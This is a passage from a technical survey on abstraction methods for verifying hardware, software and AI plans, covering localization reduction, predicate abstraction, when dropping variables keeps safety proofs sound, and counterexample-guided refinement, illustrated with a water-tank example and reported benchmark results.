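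Their largest example was a pipelined circuit, which starts new operations before it has finished earlier ones. It had 64 registers of 64 bits each and more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states. To verify addition, they replaced each register address with one of three symbolic constants, for the two sources and the destination, or with "some other address". This reduced the 64 registers to three. They treated the contents similarly, with symbols for the two numbers and their sum, and "some other value" for everything else. Since the symbols can stand for any addresses and numbers, one check covers all of them.

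The verification took slightly less than six and a half hours. The largest version of the circuit that an earlier team had verified without such abstractions had eight 32-bit registers and took about four and a half hours. More importantly, verification time with abstraction rose in proportion to both the register width and the number of registers, whereas in the earlier work it rose with the square of the width and the cube of the number of registers.

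### Localization reduction

Choosing those abstractions took some ingenuity. A simpler method keeps some of the variables and drops the rest. Robert Kurshan of Bell Labs developed this into *localization reduction*, which became a standard technique for verifying hardware.

A circuit stores its state in registers, and logic computes each register's next value from the current values of certain others. Localization starts by keeping only the registers that the property mentions, perhaps a few close to them, and the logic that computes their next values. It removes all other registers. If a removed register feeds into the remaining logic, its output becomes a free input, which can take any value at any step. Removed registers that don't feed into that logic are left out of the model entirely.

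In *Symbolic Localization Reduction with Reconstruction Layering and Backtracking*, Barner, Geist and Gringauze define the abstract model as a projection. It has a step between two settings of the kept variables if the removed variables can take values before and after the step that make it a step of the concrete model. This is existential abstraction with an α that drops variables. The four-state tank is an example, where q is the removed register and open_valve reads a free input instead of q.

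Localization removes variables, as ALPINE does, and the list of surviving variables doesn't show which method was used. The methods differ in how they treat conditions that mention a removed variable. To remove q, ALPINE would strike the condition "if q is 1" from open_valve, so the action would always open the valve. Localization keeps the condition and gives q an arbitrary value, so the valve may stay shut.

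In *Combining Software and Hardware Verification Techniques*, Kurshan, Levin and colleagues (2002) describe localization as removing the parts of a design that are irrelevant to the property. Their tool does this at the start of model checking. Nobody knows in advance exactly which parts are irrelevant, but the free inputs make it safe to guess. If a removed register did matter, the model checker may report a counterexample that the real register would have prevented, though it will not miss a concrete run into a bad state.

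Baumgartner and Mony write in *Maximal Input Reduction of Sequential Netlists via Synergistic Reparameterization and Localization Strategies* that automatic verification generally takes resources exponential in the number of inputs, so adding free inputs can make it harder. Removing one register whose logic reads twenty others avoids this problem, but keeping it and removing the twenty may leave twenty new inputs. Their method therefore looks for the place to cut the circuit that leaves the fewest inputs.

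Researchers disagree about whether localization is too coarse, since it either keeps a variable whole or drops it entirely. Clarke and colleagues (2003) count this as a drawback, because a finer α could keep, say, only whether x is less than y and make the abstract model smaller. Barner and colleagues at IBM tried those methods on their industrial circuits and mostly ran out of memory. They went back to keeping or dropping whole variables, arguing that finer abstractions needed more rounds of refinement for little benefit. They also changed how the tool checks counterexamples, so we can't tell from their better results which kind of α is preferable. The answer probably differs between hardware, where a single register holds little information, and software, where a single variable can hold a great deal.

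### Predicate abstraction

Software may have infinitely many states, for example if it stores a list of any length. A model that keeps such a variable whole is still infinite, but dropping the variable may remove information the proof needs. *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* (Graf and Saidi, 1997) solved this with what became known as *predicate abstraction*. The user chooses a few *predicates*, yes-or-no statements about the variables, and an abstract state records only which of them are true. k predicates give at most 2ᵏ abstract states, however many concrete states there are.

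A program cannot find the abstract steps by checking infinitely many concrete states one by one, so Graf and Saidi use a theorem prover, PVS. For each abstract state and action, their tool first tries to prove that the action is unavailable in every concrete state the abstract state represents. If the proof succeeds, the tool adds no abstract step. Otherwise, for each predicate, it tries to prove that the predicate is always true after the action, or that it is always false. If neither proof succeeds, the tool allows both values.

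An abstraction might track the predicates "x is positive" and "x is even" across the assignment x := x + 2. From the abstract state "not positive, even", the prover can show that x stays even. It cannot show that x becomes positive, because −4 becomes −2, or that x stays non-positive, because 0 becomes 2. The abstract state therefore has two successors, "positive, even" and "not positive, even".

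A prover may also fail to find a proof that exists. If it could not prove that adding 2 preserves evenness, the tool would include two successors in which x is odd. The program has no such steps, but the abstraction would still be an over-approximation. Failed proofs only add behaviour, so a safety proof remains valid as long as the prover never proves a falsehood. The tool also loses accuracy by deciding each predicate separately. If two predicates are both undecided, it allows all four combinations unless it has already ruled some out.

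Graf and Saidi tried this on the alternating-bit protocol, which sends messages over an unreliable channel. The protocol tags each message with a single bit so that the receiver can tell a new message from a repeat. They wanted to prove that the list of received messages always equals the list of sent messages or lacks only the latest one. An earlier method of theirs, which worked backwards from the property, never finished.

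They began with two predicates from the protocol's conditions, which test whether the bits have their expected values. PVS had to check 34 implications, and the tool produced a five-state abstract model after 68 seconds. This model was too coarse to prove the property. When they added a predicate stating that the message in the channel is the latest one sent, the tool produced the same five-state graph, but the property now held in every state.

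The abstraction has only five states, though the original system has unboundedly many, mainly because of the choice of predicates. The method also takes a lot of computation per state, since every action may need two proofs for every predicate. Graf and Saidi thought a few thousand such computations was the reasonable limit.

### Cone-of-influence reduction

Localization and predicate abstraction both make the model smaller but allow extra runs. *Cone-of-influence reduction* adds no extra runs because it removes only variables that cannot affect the property.

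To find the variables that can affect the property, a program draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to every variable on which its next value depends. It starts with the variables in the property, follows the arrows, and collects every variable it reaches. It then deletes all variables outside this set, which is called the cone of influence.

The tank's property contains v and h. The next value of v depends on q, because open_valve works only with power, so q is inside the cone and has to stay. Suppose the tank also had an indicator lamp that lights up when the heater is on. The lamp depends on h, but nothing depends on the lamp, so it is outside the cone, and deleting it halves the number of states.

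Here deletion is harmless and requires no free input. The next values of the kept variables depend only on kept variables, so they behave the same with or without the rest of the model. Every concrete run gives a run of the smaller model when you ignore the deleted variables. You can also extend every run of the smaller model to a concrete run by letting the deleted variables follow their own rules, provided those rules always allow some next value, as they do in a circuit. The safety question and the goal question therefore have the same answers in both models. In Grumberg's terms, preservation is *strong*, meaning that the property holds in the small model if and only if it holds in the large one. Existential abstraction in general gives only *weak* preservation, so a property that fails in the small model may still hold in the large one.

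A method that loses nothing can't remove much from a system in which almost everything affects almost everything else, directly or indirectly. Clarke and his 2003 co-authors ran into this limit with a Fujitsu circuit design of about 350 variables. They added cone-of-influence reduction to NuSMV, a widely used model checker, but NuSMV still could not verify the design. To make the model small enough, they had to hide variables inside the cone.

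## When dropping a variable keeps a safety proof valid

A variable inside the cone of influence can affect the property, so the method of hiding it matters. Model checkers let the variable take any value, while ABSTRIPS and ALPINE delete the conditions that mention it. Deletion is sound for safety in the simplest planning language, but often not in richer ones.

### Plain STRIPS

Plain STRIPS, the simplest version of the language in which planners describe actions, has no conditional effects, and its preconditions are lists of values that must all hold. Bäckström and Jonsson used a language of this kind to compare five ways of simplifying planning problems, including those of ABSTRIPS and ALPINE. They studied how each method affects search, but one of their proofs also establishes when dropping a variable keeps a safety proof valid.

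Let K be the set of variables the modeller keeps, and write s|K for the part of a state s that gives their values. Suppose an action with precondition p and effect e leads from s to t in the concrete model. Then s satisfies p, and t is s overwritten with e.

- ABSTRIPS shortens the precondition to p|K and changes nothing else. Since s satisfies all of p, it also satisfies p|K, so the relaxed model has the same step from s to t.
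- ALPINE shortens the precondition to p|K and the effect to e|K. The abstract state s|K satisfies p|K. The new value of a kept variable x is e[x] if the effect mentions x, and s[x] if it doesn't. Neither depends on a dropped variable, so the step leads from s|K to t|K.

Deleting part of a precondition can only add states in which the action applies, so every concrete step has an abstract counterpart. Every run has one too, by the same induction as for existential abstraction.

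Bäckström and Jonsson also prove the reverse for single steps. For any step in ALPINE's model, we can give the dropped variables the values that the action's full precondition requires, which produces a concrete state where the action is available. This is always possible because a precondition never requires two values of the same variable. ALPINE's model therefore has a step exactly when some pair of concrete states has a matching one, which is the definition of existential abstraction. In plain STRIPS, a planner that deletes q and a model checker that lets q take any value produce the same abstract steps.

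The tank can be modelled in plain STRIPS if q = 1 is a precondition of open_valve instead of the condition of its effect. After the modeller drops q, open_valve is always available, and plan A has the single run (0,0) → (1,0) → (1,1), which avoids the bad state (0,1). This proof is correct because the concrete tank follows the same run when the power is on, and the plan stops before it reaches the heater when the power is off.

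Bäckström and Jonsson were surprised to find a significant computational difference between ABSTRIPS and ALPINE, given how similar the two definitions are. They pair each concrete state with every relaxed state that has the same values for the kept variables, and in ABSTRIPS's model some of these relaxed states may be unreachable. Suppose the modeller keeps u but not v, and the only action requires both to be 0 and sets u to 1. Starting from u = 0 and v = 0, the agent can reach u = 1 and v = 0. That state is paired with the relaxed state u = 1 and v = 1, which no relaxed run reaches. This doesn't affect safety proofs, which need only one reachable counterpart for each reachable concrete state.

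Planners still drop variables as ALPINE does, a technique commonly called *projection*. *Projection Abstractions in Planning Under the Lenses of Abstractions for MDPs* (2024) describes its use in *pattern databases*. The planner keeps only a few variables, solves the small problem from every abstract state, and stores the costs in a table. During the search, it looks up the abstract cost as an estimate of the real one. The estimate is never too high, because every concrete plan also works in the abstract model. If the abstraction lost concrete runs, this guarantee would fail for the same reason a safety proof would.

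### Conditional effects

The proof breaks down when effects have conditions. If the modeller strikes "if q is 1" from the original open_valve, plan A has these runs with the power off:

- Concrete: (0,0,0) → (0,0,0) → (0,0,1), which is bad.
- Abstract: (0,0) → (1,0) → (1,1), which looks safe.

The abstract model has no other run of plan A, so a model checker would wrongly report an unsafe plan as safe. Deleting the condition of an effect removes the steps in which the effect doesn't happen, whereas deleting a precondition can only add steps.

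Deleting the whole effect would be no better, because the valve would never open in the abstract model and a proof would miss any harm an open valve can cause.

Katz writes in *Red-Black Heuristics for Planning Tasks with Conditional Effects* that many planning domains require conditional effects for efficient modelling. Katz adds that Mercury, a runner-up in the 2014 International Planning Competition, compiled them away, which means rewriting them as ordinary actions. For the tank, open_valve would become one action that requires q = 1 and opens the valve, and another that requires q = 0 and does nothing.

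The compiled model is plain STRIPS, so dropping q is now sound for safety. Both versions of open_valve are available in every abstract state, and one of them leaves the valve shut. But the check of plan A must let the environment choose between the versions. If the planner chooses, it will pick the one that works, and the false proof returns. Compiling can also make the model much larger, since an action with k independent conditions may split into 2ᵏ versions.

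Knoblock's ALPINE accepts conditional effects but treats them as unconditional when it computes the levels of its hierarchy. This is harmless because it can only add arrows between facts, which at worst produces a hierarchy with fewer levels. Using the same shortcut in the abstract model would cause the error above.

### Failed preconditions

A physical system may carry on after a failed precondition, where the plan in the model stops. Suppose again that q = 1 is a precondition of open_valve, and that the controller sends its commands without checking the power:

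- Model: open_valve is unavailable, and plan A stops in (0,0,0).
- Tank: the valve stays shut, the heater starts, and the tank ends up in (0,0,1).

The concrete model is already wrong because it lacks this run, but dropping q makes the mistake harder to notice. Without q, plan A appears to work every time, so a reader can't see that it sometimes stops and may not think to ask what the controller does then.

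The modeller can fix this by adding steps for failed attempts. If a failed attempt changes nothing, the precondition becomes the condition of an effect, and deleting that condition is no longer safe. If a failed attempt damages something, the model has to include the damage.

### Negation and derived variables

Deleting a simple negated precondition, such as "the alarm is not on", is as harmless as deleting any other. Problems start when the modeller deletes something inside a negation. Suppose an interlock blocks the heater only if the valve is closed and an alarm is on at the same time. Dropping the alarm changes the precondition of start_heater:

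- Concrete: not (valve closed and alarm on).
- Abstract: not (valve closed).

The concrete model lets the heater start while the valve is closed if the alarm is off, but the abstract model never lets it start while the valve is closed. Deleting a condition normally makes a precondition easier to satisfy, but deleting one inside a negation makes it harder, so the abstract model is missing steps that the concrete model allows.

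Such negations are easy to overlook when a model has *derived variables*, which are computed by rules from other variables and are false unless some rule makes them true. Suppose a model has the rule "blocked if the valve is closed and the alarm is on", and start_heater requires "blocked" to be false. Deleting the alarm from the rule then causes the same error, although the text of start_heater doesn't change.

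The same issue comes up in answer set programming, where a programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds the sets of facts that the rules justify, called answer sets. *Omission-based Abstraction for Answer Set Programs* (Saribatur and Eiter, 2020) gives an example with two answer sets, {a, c} and {b, d}. A constraint forbids b and c from holding together, which excludes neither set. If dropping b and d shortens the constraint to "c must not hold", {a, c} no longer has a counterpart in the abstract program.

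Saribatur and Eiter therefore delete the whole constraint if it mentions a dropped fact. When an ordinary rule loses a condition, they turn its conclusion into a choice, so it may or may not hold. They prove that every original answer set then survives, minus the dropped facts. Here, {a, c} stays the same and {b, d} becomes the empty set. The abstract program also gains a spurious answer set, {c}.

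Programmers of planning software can make a similar mistake. A developer of Fast Downward, a widely used planner, recalled that one of its implementations had probably at some point treated rules for derived variables as free actions. Such an action can make a variable true but never false. If a derived variable was true and the goal required it to be false, the planner would conclude that the goal was unreachable. It would therefore miss a solution, just as a safety check with the same error would miss a bad state. A planner can avoid the problem by assuming that the variable can become false at any time.

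### Properties that mention the dropped variable

The safety property may itself mention the variable that the modeller wants to drop. The result then depends on whether the property describes the bad states or the safe ones. Two examples of dropping v:

- The bad states, "heater on and valve closed", become "heater on".
- The safe states, "pressure normal and valve open", become "pressure normal".

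When a description joins its conditions with "and", dropping one makes it cover more states. For a description of the bad states, this causes false alarms at worst, but for a description of the safe states, a proof may then succeed even though a valve is closed. If the conditions are joined with "or", dropping one makes the description cover fewer states, so the two effects are reversed.

Projection shortens a planning goal by keeping only the part about the remaining variables. If the goal describes the bad state as a list of values that must all hold, the shortened goal still matches every bad state, though it may also match safe ones.

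### Actions inserted later

The actions that a planner inserts to refine an abstract plan may lead through bad states. Let q = 1 be a precondition of open_valve once more, and add an action called reset, which restores the power but also switches on the heater. If the power is off at the start, the plan changes as follows:

- Abstract plan, without q: open_valve, start_heater.
- Refined plan: reset, open_valve, start_heater.

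After reset, the heater is on and the valve is closed. The abstract model still over-approximates, since it includes reset. Checking all its runs would have found the bad state. But a proof based only on the runs of the abstract plan doesn't cover the refined plan, which has an extra action.

Ordered monotonicity, ALPINE's guarantee that refinement does not change the facts in the abstract plan, removes much of the danger. If inserted actions never change a kept variable, the refined plan passes through the same abstract states but stays in some of them longer. It therefore cannot reach a new bad state if the kept variables are enough to define the bad states.

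In the example, ALPINE would add an arrow from q to h because reset changes both. It would therefore never drop q while keeping h.

However, ALPINE chooses its levels based on the goal. A variable that matters only for safety may appear in the model only as a side effect, and ALPINE can put side effects at the bottom of the hierarchy. A safety proof from the top level is valid only if the safety variables are kept there and no action inserted later changes them.

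### Ignoring delete effects

Some planners keep all the variables but ignore *delete effects*, which are effects that make a fact false. Facts then only accumulate, and the planner uses this simpler problem to estimate how far it is from the goal. Bäckström and Jonsson show with a single variable and a single action that this can lose steps:

- Concrete: the action requires v = 1 and sets v to 0.
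- Abstract: the action requires v = 1 and changes nothing.

No abstract step matches the concrete step from 1 to 0. If the action closes the valve while the heater is on, the abstract model misses the bad state.

How the modeller writes the facts also matters. Suppose "valve open" and "valve closed" are separate facts, and every condition, including the description of the bad states, only requires facts to be true. In the abstraction, closing the valve makes "valve closed" true and leaves "valve open" true as well. No real valve is both open and closed, but the abstract state contains every fact that is true in the concrete state. Every available action therefore stays available, and every bad state still counts as bad, so a safety proof is valid.

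For models with negative conditions, one can keep the original steps and add versions of them without delete effects. *Implicit Abstraction Heuristics* (2014) uses this construction to show that ignoring delete effects can count as an abstraction. The resulting model is trivially sound for safety because it contains the whole concrete model, but for the same reason, checking it exhaustively takes no less work.

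### Two rewriting rules

A more general repair comes from Srivastava, Russell and Pinto (2016), in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*. To drop a variable p, they apply two rules to the text of each action:

1. If p appears in the action's precondition or in the condition of an effect, then the effect that depends on it may or may not happen.
2. If an effect changes p, delete that part of the effect.

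In the tank example, dropping q turns open_valve from "if q is 1, set v to 1" into "set v to 1 or do nothing". The action start_heater doesn't mention q, so it stays the same. No action changes q, so the second rule never applies. The resulting model is the existential abstraction with four states, in which plan A is unsafe and plan B is safe. A program can construct it by editing one line, without listing any concrete states.

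The rules are sound for safety because the rewritten action allows the effect either to happen or not, which covers both the concrete states where the condition on p holds and those where it doesn't. The first rule also covers a controller that continues after a failed precondition, as long as the failed attempt changes nothing.

The rules may allow more than existential abstraction does, because each rewritten effect can independently happen or not. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can place a block from the left or the right, and its gripper ends up on that side. Once the test for the direction is removed, the rules produce one optional effect for the left and another for the right. The gripper may then be on the left, the right, both sides or neither.

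These extra outcomes can cause false alarms but not false proofs. They are a bigger problem for a planner, which can no longer guarantee that the gripper ends up on the left, even though the robot could approach from the left. For such cases, Srivastava and colleagues use angelic outcomes, meaning that the agent chooses which outcome occurs.

If p appears in no condition, the first rule never applies. Srivastava and colleagues prove that a deterministic model then stays deterministic, because an action changes all the concrete states represented by an abstract state in the same way. The tank's indicator lamp, for example, appears in no condition.

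### When outcomes depend on earlier actions

Srivastava and colleagues call an abstraction *Markovian* if the possible outcomes of an abstract action depend only on the current abstract state and not on how the system got there. One can test this by computing the outcomes of a sequence of actions in two ways. The first method starts from all the concrete states behind an abstract state, carries out the sequence, and abstracts the end states. The second carries out the same sequence one abstract step at a time. The abstraction is Markovian if both methods always give the same set of abstract end states.

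Their main example is a robot that picks up a block and places it somewhere else. Placing moves the block only if the gripper holds it. If the modeller drops the variable that records whether the gripper holds the block, the rewritten "place" may or may not move it. Picking up the block with an empty gripper and then placing it always moves it in the concrete model, but in the abstract model the block may stay where it was, because the state after the pickup doesn't record that the robot is holding it.

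The original tank passes the test. After any number of attempts to open the valve, both methods allow it to be open or closed. (The abstract model's extra runs don't matter here, because the test compares only end states.) It fails the test if we add an action power_on, which sets q to 1. The second rule turns power_on into an action that does nothing. Consider the plan power_on, open_valve, start_heater:

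| Model | Possible end states (v, h) |
|---|---|
| Concrete | (1,1) |
| Abstract | (1,1) or (0,1) |

The plan is safe, but a model checker reports that it can reach the bad state (0,1). Srivastava and colleagues prove that an abstraction is non-Markovian exactly when some sequence of actions fixes the hidden details in a way that rules out an outcome the abstract model still allows. Here power_on guarantees that q is 1, so the valve cannot stay shut.

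A non-Markovian abstraction made with these rules is still sound for safety, because going one abstract step at a time can only add end states. But it may be useless for finding plans. In the block example, no abstract action is certain to move a block, so no plan is certain to succeed. A modeller may then be tempted to write that "place" always works. This lets the planner find plans again, but also allows the false proofs that the rules were meant to prevent.

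### Blocksworld without geometry

Srivastava and colleagues find a similar problem in Blocksworld. In the standard version, the robot can pick up any block that has nothing on top of it, as long as the gripper is empty. A real arm also needs a collision-free path to the block. Whether one exists depends on the position of the robot's base, the shapes of the arm and the blocks, and the grip. Blocksworld includes none of this, so a plan may require the robot to pick up a block surrounded by others. They write that the standard model would fit a robot that hangs from an infinitely high ceiling and lifts blocks with suction or a magnet.

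Blocksworld leaves out geometry, so it has no steps for collisions. An arm that reaches for an obstructed block may knock others over, and no safety proof about the model covers that. If an obstructed pickup were impossible instead, the missing geometry would be an ordinary dropped precondition, and the plan would stop without doing harm.

In the 2018 position paper *Safe Goal-Directed Autonomy and the Need for Sound Abstractions*, Srivastava argues that this makes abstraction a safety problem. Engineers commonly let a planner choose the order of actions in an abstract model, then have a motion planner or controller carry them out one by one. This relies on each action having the effect the abstract model predicts. Srivastava cites robotics research in which planners that do well on standard Blocksworld produced unsafe solutions, even with perfect sensors and motors and no stacked blocks.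 He concludes that this potential for unsafe behaviour effectively rules out safely deploying general-purpose AI agents.

That conclusion seems too strong. A motion planner that checks for collisions won't move the arm if it finds no clear path, so the bad abstract plan only wastes time. Such a plan is dangerous if the lower level doesn't check for collisions, or if stopping halfway through is unsafe.

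One repair is to include accidents in the model, but Srivastava objects that each time the robot moves its hand, the model would need an outcome for every subset of the movable objects in the room that could be knocked over. With 20 objects, that is more than a million outcomes. In an earlier version of the joint paper, Srivastava and colleagues gave the example of a robot emptying a dishwasher. Its model would have to allow for fragments of dishes all over the kitchen whenever the arm moves.

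The number of outcomes is a weaker objection for model checkers than for planners that list them all. A model checker can give each object a free input, so 20 objects need 20 inputs, though many inputs can still slow it down. Srivastava's other objection, that such a model rules out plans that would work in reality, is more serious, because hardly any plan can be proved safe if any movement can break anything.

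Srivastava and colleagues propose marking such effects as undetermined. The "place" action would be marked as possibly creating obstructions, and a separate geometric program would work out which ones when a plan depends on them. The abstract model is then imprecise but not wrong, and the planner can distinguish uncertainty caused by the abstraction from uncertainty in the world.

### What can replace a dropped detail

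The table assumes that conditions and descriptions of states are lists of values that must all hold, except where it mentions negation.

| What the modeller drops | What replaces it | Does a safety proof carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| A variable that neither the property nor any condition mentions | Nothing | Yes |
| Part of a precondition | Nothing | Yes, if the system stops when the precondition fails |
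| Part of a precondition | The action may or may not take effect | Yes, if a failed attempt changes nothing |
| The condition of an effect | Nothing, so the effect always happens | No |
| The condition of an effect | The effect may or may not happen | Yes |
| A condition inside a negation | Nothing | No |
| A condition in the rule for a derived variable | Nothing | Not if another condition requires the variable to be false |
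| A condition in the rule for a derived variable | The variable may or may not be true | Yes |
| Part of the description of the bad states | Nothing | Yes, with more false alarms |
| Part of the description of the safe states | Nothing | No |
| Conditions that a planner will satisfy later by inserting actions | Nothing | For the refined plan, only if the inserted actions leave the kept variables alone |
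| Delete effects | Nothing | Only if all conditions and the description of the bad states require facts to be true |

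## Refining an abstract model with counterexamples

The drawback of over-approximation is false alarms. In the extreme case of Srivastava's robot, any movement might knock over any subset of the objects in the room, so a model checker would raise a false alarm for nearly every plan.

A counterexample is *spurious*, or a false alarm, if no concrete run matches it. It is still useful, because its abstract run goes through some abstract state that is too coarse. *Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement* (CEGAR) uses the run to find that state and adds detail there. Kurshan's earlier localization reduction did this with whole variables, restoring some of them whenever a counterexample was spurious. *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000), by Clarke, Grumberg, Jha, Lu and Veith, extended the idea to existential abstraction in general, and a longer article followed in 2003.

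### The loop

The method has four steps:

1. Build a coarse abstract model.
2. Check it. If no abstract run reaches a bad state, the concrete model is safe, and the loop ends.
3. Otherwise, replay the counterexample in the concrete model. If some concrete run matches it, report a real fault and end.
4. If no concrete run matches, find the abstract state where the replay breaks down, split it so that the counterexample disappears, and go back to step 2.

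To build the initial model, Clarke and colleagues collect the conditions in the program and the property, and merge states that satisfy the same conditions. In one of their examples, x and y each range from 0 to 2, and the conditions are x = y, x < y and y = 2. The nine pairs of values then form five groups. One group contains (0,0) and (1,1), because both satisfy only x = y.

The replay tracks sets of concrete states, so it covers every concrete run along the abstract path at once. For a counterexample a₁, a₂, …, aₙ, it computes

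- S₁, the initial states in γ(a₁);
- Sᵢ, the states in γ(aᵢ) that some state in Sᵢ₋₁ can step to.

If none of these sets is empty, the fault is real. Choosing any state in Sₙ and then a predecessor in each earlier set gives a matching run. If some set is empty, the counterexample is spurious, and the last abstract state before the first empty set is the *failure state*. The replay usually takes much less work than checking the concrete model, because it follows a single abstract path.

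A small example has twelve concrete states in four groups: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {7, 8, 9} and {10, 11, 12}. The abstract counterexample visits the groups in order. The replay gives S₁ = {1, 2, 3}, S₂ = {4, 5, 6}, S₃ = {9} and S₄ = ∅, so the failure state is {7, 8, 9}. Its three members play different roles:

- State 9 is a *dead-end* state. The replay reaches it but cannot continue to the fourth group.
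- State 7 has a step to the fourth group, but the replay never reaches it. Clarke and colleagues call it a "bad" state, although it need not be unsafe, so *misleading* is a clearer word.
- State 8 is *irrelevant*. The replay doesn't reach it, and it has no step to the fourth group.

The abstract model has a step from the third group to the fourth only because states 7 and 9 share an abstract state. Separating them removes the counterexample, and state 8 can be grouped with either.

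Some properties, such as that a system eventually grants every request, have counterexamples that end in a loop. The replay must then determine whether the concrete system can follow that loop forever. Different concrete loops may have different lengths, so waiting for the sets Sᵢ to repeat could take exponentially many rounds. Clarke and colleagues prove that far fewer rounds are enough. If the smallest abstract state in the loop represents m concrete states, a concrete run that goes round m + 1 times must visit one of them twice, and it can repeat the part in between forever.

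### Choosing a split

Several different splits can usually separate the dead-end states from the misleading ones, and the best split creates the fewest new abstract states. In one example, a failure state covers nine combinations of values for two variables. One split divides it into six abstract states and another into four.

Finding the smallest split is NP-hard. The failure state can be drawn as a table, with one variable's values as columns and the other's as rows. The method splits each variable's values separately, so every cut runs through the whole table. Two columns can stay together unless some row has a dead-end state in one and a misleading state in the other. Irrelevant states can be grouped with either kind, so column 1 may be compatible with column 2, and column 2 with column 3, while columns 1 and 3 conflict. Merging the columns into as few as possible is then as hard as dividing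 a graph into the fewest groups in which every two points are joined by an edge, which is NP-hard.

Without irrelevant states, the smallest split is unique, and a program can find it in polynomial time. Clarke and colleagues therefore treat irrelevant states as misleading. This always removes the counterexample, but it may create more abstract states than necessary.

The loop always ends if the concrete model is finite. Each refinement divides at least one abstract state into two non-empty parts, and a model with N concrete states allows at most N − 1 such divisions. After N − 1 divisions, every abstract state represents a single concrete state, so no counterexample can be spurious. For a circuit with 500 bits of memory, N is 2⁵⁰⁰, so the loop is practical only if it stops much earlier.

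### The tank with power known and unknown

In the tank model without q, plan A has the counterexample (0,0) → (0,0) → (0,1). The result of replaying it depends on what the concrete model assumes about the power at the start. Concrete states are again written (q, v, h).

| Step of the replay | Power known to be on | Power unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Start, in (0,0) | (1,0,0) | (1,0,0) and (0,0,0) |
| After open_valve, in (0,0) | None | (0,0,0) |
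| After start_heater, in (0,1) | – | (0,0,1) |
| Result | Spurious | Real fault |

If the power is known to be on, open_valve always opens the valve, so no concrete run stays in (0,0). The dead-end state is (1,0,0), and the misleading state is (0,0,0), where the valve would stay shut. These two states differ only in q, so the refinement has to restore q. In the refined model, plan A has only one run, (1,0,0) → (1,1,0) → (1,1,1), which proves the plan safe.

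If the power is unknown, the replay succeeds and finds a concrete run that starts with q = 0. From this run, an engineer learns that the plan is unsafe and that the cause is missing power, a cause the abstract counterexample did not show.

### Results on hardware

Clarke and colleagues compared their method with NuSMV plus cone-of-influence reduction. On three industrial designs with 72, 101 and 190 variables, their method was about 11, 15 and 41 times faster. On four public designs with 6 to 50 variables, it was 1.2 to 4.3 times faster. By their own figures, the memory saving during checking was between twofold and sevenfold on six of the seven designs, although they describe it as an order of magnitude.

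The largest test was the Fujitsu design that NuSMV had failed to verify, which is part of a multimedia processor. The loop abstracted 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, needed only three refinements, and found a previously unknown bug. An earlier team had checked the same design with a method that searched only where the user directed it, so it could miss errors.

Before the loop started, people had already simplified the processor, whose original description had about 61,500 lines of code. Leaving out three kinds of operational unit reduced it to about 4,000 registers. Fujitsu's engineers then removed the data path by hand, which left about 500 one-bit memory elements. The loop's guarantee covers only this last model, so a safety proof carries over to the whole chip only if the manual cuts were also over-approximations.

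### Refining a plan instead of a model

Like CEGAR, ABSTRIPS starts from a coarse model and adds detail when an abstract plan fails, but it refines the plan rather than the model, and its sequence of models is fixed in advance. If an abstract plan sends the robot through a closed door, ABSTRIPS inserts an action that opens it. CEGAR would instead add the state of the door to the model and search again, so the next plan might take a different route.

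ABSTRIPS always continues down to the concrete model, but the refinement loop can end a safety check at any level where no abstract run reaches a bad state. Because the loop may stop before restoring most of the dropped detail, each of its models must over-approximate the concrete one.

### Planners adopt the loop

Chatterjee, Henzinger, Jhala and Majumdar applied the refinement loop to planning in *Counterexample-guided Planning* (2005). Their planner starts with no variables in its abstract model. When an abstract plan fails in the concrete model, the planner adds every variable that appears in the proof of the failure. It stops when it finds a plan that works or when the abstract model has no plan.

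They also proposed a version for games against an opponent. Seipp and Helmert (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Cartesian Abstraction Refinement for Classical Planning*, report that this version is incorrect. Its abstract model keeps a move of the player only if every concrete state in the group allows it. In a four-state example, this removes the player's best option, staying in one state forever for an average reward of 1, so the algorithm would output an upper bound of 0.5.

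Seipp and Helmert use the loop for *optimal planning*, where the planner must find a cheapest plan. Their program searches the abstract model for a cheapest plan and tries to carry it out in the concrete model, which can fail in three ways:

- The next action is unavailable.
- The action leads to a concrete state outside the abstract state that the plan expects.
- The plan ends in a state that is not a goal.

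In each case, the program splits the abstract state where the failure occurred, separating the concrete state the replay reached from those in which the plan could have continued. Planning models of this kind are deterministic and have one initial state, so the replay only has to follow one concrete state at a time.

In one example, a robot must carry a ball from room A to room B. The first abstract model has a single state, which counts as a goal state, so the estimated cost is 0. Four refinements increase the number of abstract states to five, and the estimates after each refinement are 1, 2, 2 and 3. The last abstract plan is to grab the ball, move to room B and drop it, which also works in the concrete model.

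Large problems usually exhaust the available time or memory before this happens. The planner can then stop refining and use the abstract costs to guide a search of the concrete model. As with pattern databases, the estimates are never too high, so the search still finds a lowest-cost plan. A safety check that stops early is much less useful, because an unresolved counterexample does not show whether the system is safe.

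#### Cartesian abstraction

Seipp and Helmert wanted splits that add as little detail as possible. In a *Cartesian abstraction*, each abstract state gives every variable a set of allowed values and represents every combination of those values. Different abstract states can therefore keep different amounts of detail about the same variable.

The tank shows the advantage. Restoring q everywhere, as localization would, doubles the number of abstract states from four to eight. A Cartesian abstraction can split only (0,0), which gives five:

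- power on, valve closed, heater off;
- power off, valve closed, heater off;
- valve open, heater off;
- valve closed, heater on;
- valve open, heater on.

These five are enough to prove plan A safe when the power is on at the start, because q no longer matters once the valve is open.

Cartesian abstract states also make it quick to test whether an action leads from one abstract state to another, which a refinement run may have to do millions of times. The test takes time proportional to the total number of values the variables can have. *Merge-and-shrink* abstractions, a more general kind that many planners use, can group states in any way, but Seipp and Helmert calculate that a single test can then take 100 million steps or more.

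#### How many problems it solves

Seipp and Helmert tested the method on 1,667 problems from planning competitions, with 30 minutes and 2 GiB of memory for each. All the planners used the same search and differed only in how they estimated costs.

| Source of the cost estimates | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One Cartesian abstraction | 682 |
| Small pattern databases, combined by post-hoc optimization | 737 |
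| Merge-and-shrink | 752 |
| Several Cartesian abstractions, one for each landmark or goal | 790 |
| Pattern databases chosen by hill climbing | 860 |

A *landmark* is a fact that every plan must make true at some point. Building a separate abstraction for each landmark or goal makes the abstractions focus on different parts of the problem. The planner divides each action's cost among the abstractions, so that it counts no cost twice, and adds up their estimates. Running the refinement loop repeatedly on the original problem did not help. With ten abstractions, the planner solved 682 problems, no more than with one, and with a thousand it solved only 515, probably because the abstractions mostly covered the same parts.

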